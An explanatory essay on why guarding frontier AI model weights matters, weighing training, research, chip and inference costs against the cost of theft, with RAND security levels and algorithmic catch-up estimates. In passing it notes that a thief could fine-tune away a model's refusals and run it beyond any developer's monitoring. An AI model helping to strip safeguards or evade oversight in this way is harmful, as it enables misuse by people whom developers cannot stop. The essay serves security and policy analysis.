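# The cost gap between training and copying AI models as a reason to guard model weights

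## What model weights are and why they are guarded

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine most of what the model can do. A frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, but anyone who has the file containing its weights can copy it for almost nothing. The cost gap is the cost of building a model of a given capability minus the cost of obtaining a copy of an existing one. Much of the case for guarding weights to keep dangerous AI from spreading rests on this gap. The strength of that case depends on how wide the gap is and how long it stays wide.

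### From training to a file

Today's language models are neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and its own constant (a bias, usually counted among the weights), applies a simple transformation, and passes on the result. Engineers decide how many layers there are and how the units connect, but training sets the weights.

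The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two main stages of training. The first is pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the network usually has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. When the prediction is off, an algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet a good assistant.

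Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning) or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). This takes less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. It changes the values of the weights but not how many there are. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Kimi K3, the model it started from, both have 2.8 trillion weights, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes largely from post-training. Because the weights store this safeguard along with the model's abilities, anyone who has them can remove the safeguard through further training.

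The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Someone who steals the model's weights skips both that run and the many experiments that came before it.

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer passes a user's question through the model's layers, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a copy keeps working exactly like the original no matter how often people use it. The owner loses nothing visible when someone else makes a copy.

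Kimi K3 is an example of such a file, and anyone can download it because Moonshot AI publishes it as an open-weight model. The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights at four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted when the weights came out in July 2026. The difference is presumably scaling factors and some numbers in a finer format. An ordinary hard drive holds that much, and a one-gigabit connection carries it in about three and a half hours. At release, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat Kimi K3 on one test of office-type work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By the time Willison wrote, seven companies were already selling access to it, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million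 tokens written.

Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. It has to work before model weights spread, because they cannot be "unreleased" afterwards (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024).

### RAND's argument for starting with the weights

An AI developer has plenty worth stealing besides weights: training data, source code, the design of its models. The best-known argument for protecting the weights first comes from RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote after interviewing some thirty experts in security and AI. RAND's main reason concerns cost. (It also held that weights are easier to guard than algorithms, a reason that does not depend on cost.)

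Making the weights of a frontier model takes computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that make training work well at that scale, all of which are scarce. RAND cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year), and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. GPT-4's training data is rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. RAND conceded that someone who cannot steal the weights can still try to reproduce them, but they would need all of these inputs.

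According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two other things to run the model. The first is computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. (The text also gives this as $0.0065 "per word", which must mean per thousand words, given RAND's conversion of four tokens to three words.) The second is the model's architecture, the plan of layers and connections that determines how a computer uses the weights. RAND did not count on the architecture as a barrier, since a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

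These figures are from 2024. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million buys 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. A thief would have to produce that much text with a stolen GPT-4 before running it cost as much as training it. A thief working alone would probably pay more per token and reach that point sooner, because inference is cheapest on machines that serve many users at once. The inference figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, is still reasonably accurate, since Kimi K3's prices in 2026 lie on either side of it. But models can now use many more tokens per answer. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from letting models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so one answer to a hard question can take far more computing power than it did when RAND wrote.

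Nevo gave a looser version in an interview, which Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that anyone who gets the weights directly bypasses "at least hundreds of millions of dollars" in costs, and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure. He called the cost of inference "negligible". The thief would still need the architecture and enough knowledge of machine learning to run the model, but he called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes". His figure went beyond the two estimates he had just cited, neither of which reaches $200 million. But he was right that costs were rising rapidly. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

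Nevo was more cautious than RAND's text about the architecture. He thought a thief could not always fully work it out from the weights. How much that matters is hard to judge from outside. Moonshot AI's summary of Kimi K3's architecture fits in a short table, which lists details such as its 93 layers and 896 experts (blocks of units), of which the model uses 16 for any one token. Running the model also takes code that implements the less common parts of the design. Writing that code is substantial work for a skilled team, but on a far smaller scale than a training run.

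Theft also lets an attacker avoid supervision. A developer can monitor customers who use a model through its servers and cut off those who misuse it, but it cannot monitor a thief who runs the model privately. The thief can also remove the trained-in refusals with further fine-tuning. An attacker therefore has a reason to steal the weights even if a subscription is cheap. This part of RAND's argument would hold even if training cost nothing, provided nobody else offered an unsupervised model of the same ability.

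In a 2023 interim version of their RAND report, quoted by Wasil and colleagues, Nevo and his co-authors wrote that having the weights could "in some (though not all) cases" let a malicious actor use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". The final 2024 version drops the qualification and calls abuse of stolen weights "eminently feasible".

### Four premises

Put as a chain of reasoning, the argument has four premises:

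1. The dangerous capability is in the weights.
2. Building the weights costs more than most actors can pay.
3. A copy is cheap to obtain and cheap to run.
4. Developers can guard the weights.

Premises 2 and 3 together describe the cost gap. Premise 1 is about where a model's abilities lie, and premise 4 is about security engineering. If all four are true, a developer that keeps its weights safe denies a dangerous capability to everyone who could not have built it themselves.

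Premise 1 is mostly true of current models, with two reservations. Developers surround a model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act on other computers, and a thief who takes only the weights must rebuild that software or find a substitute. Part of a model's performance also depends on the computing power used to run it, which can't be copied in a file. Both raise the thief's costs above the half-cent figure.

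RAND's figures of $78 million and $200 million are what the developers reportedly spent when they trained those models. For non-proliferation, the relevant figure is the reproduction cost, which is what someone else would have to spend at a given date to build an equally capable model without taking the weights. A model that is too expensive to reproduce in one year may be affordable a few years later, once better methods are public. Whether the cost is too high for "most actors" also depends on which actors are meant. $200 million is too much for nearly every criminal group and most companies, but a large state can pay it.

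Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value as soon as the next generation of models appears. He answered that this is a fair consideration for competition between countries, though a theft might still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He thought it was beside the point for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. His point about misuse is right but incomplete, since it also makes the cost of reproducing a model matter more. The cost that matters for misuse is the cost of building a model with a given level of dangerous capability, which can fall even while the newest models become more expensive.

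"Cheap to obtain" means different things for published and private models. A copy of a published model costs only as much as the download. If the developer keeps the weights private, the relevant figure is the theft cost, which is what an attacker must spend to get them against the owner's will. Guarding is meant to raise that cost, which makes this half of premise 3 less true. Once the file is out, nothing in it prevents further copying. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Deliberate theft is harder to document, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

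RAND's case for premise 4 begins with the size of the weights, since terabytes of data are easier to monitor than a few pages of design notes. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers and never have to read the whole file. The premise applies only to weights that are still private, since RAND saw no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download.

RAND proposed five security levels for rating how well a developer guards its weights, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL2 most professional hackers who look for easy targets, and one at SL3 organised cybercrime groups and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. A system at SL4 can probably stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies. SL5 concerns the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.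 RAND wrote only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these, and added that nobody could reach that level in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels do not specify how much protection a given model needs. They are still in use. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call them weight security levels to distinguish them from a parallel scale for secret training methods. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for buildings that would run models at SL5.

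## What a thief saves and what a thief still has to pay

RAND compared a training cost with a price per token. Its training figures are well out of date, and the comparison leaves out what a thief pays for the break-in. The result also depends on the thief. A laboratory a few months behind the leader could have built a similar model for much less than a newcomer could. A criminal group that wants to ask a hundred questions would pay far less to run the model than a state that wants to serve millions of people.

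### The final training run

The standard estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training runs of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. Its main method assigns each run a share of the purchase price of the chips, servers and network equipment, based on how much of their working life the run used up, and adds the cost of electricity. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). If the trend held, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

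Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental prices gives a similar growth rate, 2.6 times a year, but costs that are about twice as high on average. This probably explains why RAND's figures are so much higher than Epoch's. The full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), puts GPT-4 at $40 million and Gemini Ultra at $30 million, where RAND reported $78 million and nearly $200 million. The gap is widest for Gemini Ultra because Google makes its own chips, and Epoch charged it only an estimated production cost. The rental price is a better guide to what a thief saves, because the thief would otherwise have had to pay for the training, and hardly anyone else can get Google's chips at Google's cost.

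Neither method includes the cost of research staff. Cottier and colleagues looked more closely at four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost, including their shares in the company. Adding staff therefore raises the cost by roughly 40 to 100% over computing alone.

By 2025 training cost much more. Epoch AI's median estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that July, was $490 million. Epoch got the same figure in two ways. The first multiplied chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip Epoch uses as its reference. The second added the wear on purchased chips to the cost of about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which was $25 million to $62 million at Epoch's assumed prices. Based on the H100 rental price, training Grok 4 took roughly 240 million H100-hours,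 or 27,000 chips running for a year.

Estimates for 2026 are harder to find. Dror Poleg, who charts the record from Epoch's database, finds that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's $40 million, after inflation. That is about $400 million, which Grok 4 had already passed a year earlier. The 2.4-fold trend, continued from GPT-4, would have given about $740 million. Spending on single runs may have slowed in 2026, but it seems more likely that the database, which covers only some models, has no price for the newest ones. The companies' total computing bills kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of answering customers' questions,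 so they don't measure training costs directly, but they make it unlikely that training costs stopped rising.

### The research before the run

Before a final run, a developer runs experiments at small and medium scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released. For a long time, OpenAI was the only company for which anyone had such a figure.

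In January 2026 two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the disclosures to repeat the calculation. They compared each company's reported spending ($141 million for MiniMax over the year to September 2025, $216 million for Z.ai over the year to June 2025) with the estimated cost of the models it released. They counted releases over a year that began one quarter later, since companies pay for research some months before the result appears. Final runs made up 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI.

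The weak point is the cost of the runs, which the companies did not disclose. Denain and Wu estimated it by dividing the FLOP in each run by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. Chips in training never reach their rated speed, so they assumed 15 to 35% of it for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia's H800, which is rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the middle of both ranges gives 11 million chip-hours and about $25 million. The cheap end of both gives $12 million and the expensive end $56 million. To see how far this uncertainty spread, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations. In each draw they applied one speed and one price to every model, so the errors do not average out across models.

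They describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4 to 23.5%. This is a slight underestimate, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out research on equipment that the company owns or leases, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. These uncertainties may change the ranking of the three companies, but they don't change the finding that final runs are a minority of the spending.

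How much a thief saves depends on how much of the other 77 to 90% they would otherwise have had to spend. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier can skip much of the exploration. Ideas get out through papers, rumours, the behaviour of released models and training on their output. Sometimes it's enough to know that something is possible. If, for illustration, Grok 4's run was 9.6% of the research computing behind it, the whole effort would have cost about $5.1 billion. A newcomer with no access to anyone else's ideas would save roughly that much by stealing the weights. A rival who already knew which methods worked would have needed little beyond the run itself, and would save closer to $490 million.

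A real rival that stole a model would probably save something between the cost of the final training run and the leader's full research budget. If followers could skip exploration entirely, their final runs should take up most of their research computing, but at MiniMax and Z.ai they took up less than a quarter. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, which fits the idea that followers explore less, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. Followers also spend part of their budgets on their own ideas, which they would want to pursue even if they had stolen a model. The cost of the final run is best read as the minimum a competent rival would save, and it is much closer to that rival's actual savings than the leader's full research budget is.

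The saving covers only the stolen model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. He allows an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief could ask the model about them. To get the next generation, a thief who took only the weights has to do the research or steal again.

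### Chips that money cannot easily buy

Pricing a training run in dollars assumes that anyone with the money can buy the computing power. That is no longer true for China, the country that American officials worry about most. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, at least officially, and Chinese producers make far fewer chips than Nvidia does. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

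Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite photographs to count and size the cooling units on its roofs, which shows how much heat the buildings can shed and so how much power the machines inside can draw. They then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type in operation, together equal to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX and is the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least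 2028.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that the campus has cost $6.4 billion so far and will have cost $13.3 billion by early 2028, when it should hold the equivalent of 141,000 H100s.

Training Grok 4 took 240 million H100-hours. The Horinger campus could finish a run that size in about four months if all its chips did nothing else and Huawei's chips worked together as smoothly as Nvidia's. Colossus 2 could do it in nine days. A run ten times the size would occupy Horinger for more than three years, by which time the resulting model would be of little use. A Chinese developer can also use other sites. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, which at Cottier and Bye's conversion rate equals about 60% of Colossus 2's computing power, but those chips are divided among many buyers. Chips are also smuggled into China. A comparison of 2024 and 2025 customs records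 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of chips entering China illegally.

The cost gap in dollars therefore understates what the weights of a very large model are worth to a buyer who is short of chips, because stolen weights contain the result of chip time that the thief could not have bought. $490 million is a small sum for a major state, but training would also occupy one of its best data centres for four months, and for larger models it may have no suitable data centre.

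The chip shortage also limits a thief, who has the model's weights but not the developer's cluster. Once a developer finishes training, it can use its chips to answer questions, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that a training cluster could run millions of copies of the finished model at once.

### Breaking in

The cost of stealing weights depends on how well the owner guards them and on who is trying. In a 2024 report, RAND described each class of attacker partly by what it might spend on a single operation. Organised criminals could spend up to about $1 million. A leading state agency might spend up to $10 million on an ordinary operation and up to $1 billion on a top-priority one.

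Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, gives an example at the top of that range in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is said to have cost around $1 billion. Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they did not already. The comparison gives a useful sense of scale but probably exaggerates the price of a typical theft, because Stuxnet was built specifically to damage machinery inside a heavily protected plant. Brundage also mentions the Chinese hackers who took millions of security-clearance applications from the American government's personnel office, and nothing suggests that they needed a tool as expensive as Stuxnet. An intelligence agency has already paid for its staff and tools, so the extra cost of one more target can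 be small.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level that should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen from that report. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to resist China.

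The newspaper's account rests on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it independently, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise grade, since an outsider can easily miss a working control or a hidden flaw. But it does little to weaken the broader picture, because Anthropic had described its own security in similar terms four months earlier. In its risk report of August 2026, as Faisal relates, the company wrote that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It classed sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker) as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.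 Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the higher standard, and that it was investing heavily to get there. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

If these accounts are right, a state agency could steal the weights of a leading model in an ordinary operation, which RAND caps at about $10 million. That is around 2% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. Theft would cost criminals much more, perhaps prohibitively so.

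Better protection would burden the companies more through delays than through expense. Rosen listed isolating systems from outside networks, tighter control over suppliers and fewer employees with access, and conceded that these measures could slow the development of models. Brundage, who has inside knowledge of the industry, agrees that delay is a problem, because no company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. If one company alone accepted a 50% slowdown, for example, it would lose its lead. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

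The real cost of theft is higher than the budget of one operation, because an attempt can fail and warn the target. Banerjee notes that companies would tighten their defences after a theft, so an attacker might have only one good chance, though he suspects that attackers would in fact get several. A state would also face diplomatic damage if it were discovered. But software is making break-ins cheaper. American officials told the *New York Times* that hackers with ties to China are suspected of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to enter the systems of several American agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Artex automates attacks and lets its users go after many organisations at once. Nobody has said that model weights were among the targets, but if such tools let one team do the work of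 several, they also make stealing weights cheaper.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and no incident reported since then amounts to one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the most serious incident, in April 2026, when an unauthorised group of users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They got in through access the company had given an outside contractor, on the day its limited release began. Using a model through someone else's access is a much smaller loss to the developer than a copied file, because the developer can revoke the access. In 2023, an intruder reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. The December 2026 coverage of the two companies' security warns of what a theft would mean but reports none.

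It is unclear how reassuring that is. Brundage observes that a company may suffer a breach the public never hears about. A spy agency that had the weights would also have good reason to keep quiet.

### Paying for answers

A thief who steals a model's weights still has to pay to run the model, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this cost could come to outweigh everything the thief saved. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by making pre-training larger. OpenAI's o1 then showed that a model could also do better by using more computing power on each question. Ord's rule of thumb, drawn from earlier research, is that multiplying inference by ten does about as much good as multiplying pre-training by five. A hundredfold increase in inference would then be worth about a 25-fold increase in pre-training.

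The two routes can lead to equally capable systems, but they differ in who pays. The developer pays for pre-training once, and a thief who steals the weights gets the benefit for free, while whoever uses the model has to pay for inference on every question. Ord considers a case in which training computation stays at about the level of GPT-4 while inference per task grows by a factor of 100. Stealing the weights would then be worth no more than it was in GPT-4's day. The thief would save the cost of one GPT-4-sized training run, which falls every year, but would still face the hundredfold running costs. At anything like the scale of today's leading services, those running costs would be much larger than the training cost the thief avoided.

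At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens cost $5,000 and a trillion cost $5 million. A task is assumed to take 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, most of it the model's intermediate reasoning. The last column of the table multiplies the inference per task by 100, as in Ord's scenario.

| Use | Tasks | Tokens | Cost | Cost with 100 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
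| A few harmful tasks | 100 | 10 million | $50 | $5,000 |
| A sustained campaign | 10,000 | 1 billion | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| The work of a large organisation | 10 million | 1 trillion | $5 million | $500 million |
| A mass service | 1 billion | 100 trillion | $500 million | $50 billion |

A mass service under Ord's assumptions costs $50 billion, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill at its rate in late 2026. If all of that money went on renting chips at about $2 an hour, the chips at Horinger would need 34 years to supply that much computing. Even the third row, at the higher rate of inference, costs as much as training Grok 4. Ord is right that the weights are the smaller part of the expense for these uses, and a thief without a large supply of chips could not use the weights this way, however much money they had.

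In the first row, by contrast, someone who wants help with a hundred harmful tasks pays $50, or $5,000 if each task needs a hundred times as much inference. In the demonstration that Ord cites, OpenAI's o3 used up to 10,000 times as much computing power as the company's smallest reasoning model, and at that multiple the hundred tasks would cost $500,000. That would deter a lone amateur, but not a state and perhaps not a well-funded terrorist group. Ord notes that users can also concentrate inference on the tasks that matter, using 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard problem and the usual amount on everything else. A thief with a short list of harmful projects would benefit from this. The cost of heavy inference therefore protects best against large-scale uses and least against the few catastrophic ones that people usually have in mind when they argue for non-proliferation.

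More inference doesn't always produce better answers, which raises the thief's costs beyond those in the table. Ord points out that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which extra computing power is wasted, and that moving the plateau takes skilled researchers considerable time. A thief might have the weights of a model that its developer runs at 10,000 times the basic effort but not know how to run it that way. How much this hinders the thief depends on how much of the skill the developer trained into the model rather than built into the software around it.

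Ord's conclusion about the value of weights also depends on his assumption that training would level off. He had reasons for it in early 2025, when unnamed employees of leading companies were telling reporters that larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains. He called it one scenario among several and allowed that pre-training might keep growing at a slower rate. Spending since then does not fit a plateau. Grok 4, which came out within months of Ord's essay, cost about twelve times what Epoch estimates for GPT-4.

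Part of the reason may be that developers can use heavy inference during training as well as afterwards, which Ord discusses in the second half of his essay. His example is AlphaGo Zero, the program with which Google's DeepMind mastered the board game Go. It began with a network that could suggest moves without searching ahead. DeepMind then had two copies play 25,000 games in which each searched thousands of positions ahead before moving, which made them much stronger but much slower. Next it trained the network to predict the slow version's moves without searching, and repeated the procedure with the improved network. Each round moved the results of the search into the weights. If a language model's developer does something similar, the weights will contain the results of long reasoning done during training. Whoever steals them gets the benefit of that computation without having to repeat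 it, just as they would with a larger pre-training run.

Inference at the time of use has grown too, so both sides of Ord's comparison have moved. There is no good public figure for how the leading companies divide their computing bills between training and use. Meanwhile, running a model on given hardware keeps getting cheaper. Epoch estimates in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6 times, so the same computing power could run nearly twice as many agents as a year earlier. The evidence since 2025 suggests that weights have become more expensive to build and more valuable to steal, and that anyone who wants to use them heavily needs more chips than before. The need for chips limits what a thief can do with a model, as Ord argues, but it has not yet made the theft pointless.

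### Selling what they stole

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia would lose money selling public access to a stolen model, because it has neither the chips nor the scale to match OpenAI's prices. The one exception he considers is a model that its owner had not yet released and that offered better value than anything on sale. Even then, he expects that the owner would release the model and undercut the thief.

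The market for Kimi K3 gives his argument some support. Most of the other companies that sell access to it charged Moonshot's own price, even though they, like a thief, paid nothing for training. This is limited evidence, because Moonshot set its price knowing that others could copy the model. The owner of a secret model can charge well above its running costs to recover its research spending, and a thief with enough chips could in principle sell below that price. But the owner could cut its price in response, and customers who care about the law would stay away. A thief would also have trouble hiding. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious service to see whether it was running the stolen model.

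Selling the weights themselves to another state is more plausible, and Banerjee mentions prices of $100 million or more. But he doubts they would fetch much, partly because the buyer would face the same shortages of chips and research know-how. Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier also lower the price.

He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, if that model speeds up AI research. A lagging country could run the stolen copy in its own labs and close some of the gap. But AI research is among the uses of such models that need the most computing power. Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A thief would need enough chips to get the same help.

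## How fast the cost of reproducing a model falls

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025. A company that set out to match it a year later would pay less, because chips get cheaper and developers learn to get more out of each FLOP. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives less protection every year. How much less depends on how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls, and published estimates of that rate range from under twofold to almost sixtyfold a year.

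### Matching an old model and building a better one

A method that lets a developer reach the same result with less computation has a compute multiplier. Dario Amodei gave an example in 2025, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%. A new method with a multiplier of two halves both costs. A developer can then build the 60% model for $50 million, or still spend $100 million and get a model that solves more than 60%.

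Building the 60% model for half the money is an example of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Getting a better model for the same $100 million is frontier progress. Reproducing a model means matching a fixed level of capability, so the cost of doing so depends on catch-up progress.

Followers can make catch-up progress without closing in on the leaders. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that if a leader and a company with a tenth of its computing power adopt the same trick, the company still has a tenth.

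Catch-up is also easier to measure than progress at the frontier. Researchers need only release dates, test scores and estimates of training FLOP. To measure frontier progress, they have to guess how well older methods, such as those of 2012, would have done with far more computation than anyone used at the time. Catch-up may well be faster too, since followers can skip much of the leader's exploration and train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation).

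### Halving every eight months

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and scored each by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They then fitted statistical models relating perplexity to computation and date, to separate the gains due to extra computation from those due to better methods. They estimated that the pre-training computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14), a 2.8-fold fall each year that is usually rounded to three.

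The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. When Anson Ho returned to the subject in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he gave a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the same study, recalculated with updated data. He also relayed an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that the statistical model treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled, although some have better methods and data than others. If the skilled ones also buy the most chips, the calculation can attribute the effect of skill to computation, or the reverse. Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho conceded could be a devastating rebuttal.

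The study also leaves out post-training, where developers have made many of their gains since 2024. Public figures on the FLOP spent there are too sparse to fit a trend. Ho's best guess for training as a whole is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

### Lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, measured catch-up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch's estimates of training FLOP with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), he selected the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model and drew a best-fit line through them. The slope of the line is the rate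 of catch-up at that level.

The data cover 2023 to 2025. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year in the computation needed, which is a halving every 2.9 months. Scher also took an average weighted by how reliable he judged each level to be, which gave a 57-fold fall per year, or a halving every two months. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

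The slopes vary widely by score. The line falls twofold a year at a score of 50 and 30,000-fold at 45. The 45 line starts with Grok 3, which took a great deal of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and as Scher says, nobody had invented a tenfold improvement in that week. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the computation. A fivefold drop each month would compound to a 244-million-fold drop in a year.

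Scher's most persistent critic was Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Shah suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had driven the result, since people widely believe that their developers used more computation to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still trusted the median more. His underlying point, that a wastefully built model is cheap to match almost at once, still holds. He therefore proposed giving one figure for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. On that view, $490 million overstated the cost of reproducing Grok 4 from its first month, at least for a company with methods as good as OpenAI's.

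Shah also argued that developers tune later models to do well on the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as limitations. The index also favours recent models because it gives much weight to tasks that involve using tools, and hardly anyone trained models to do that in 2023.

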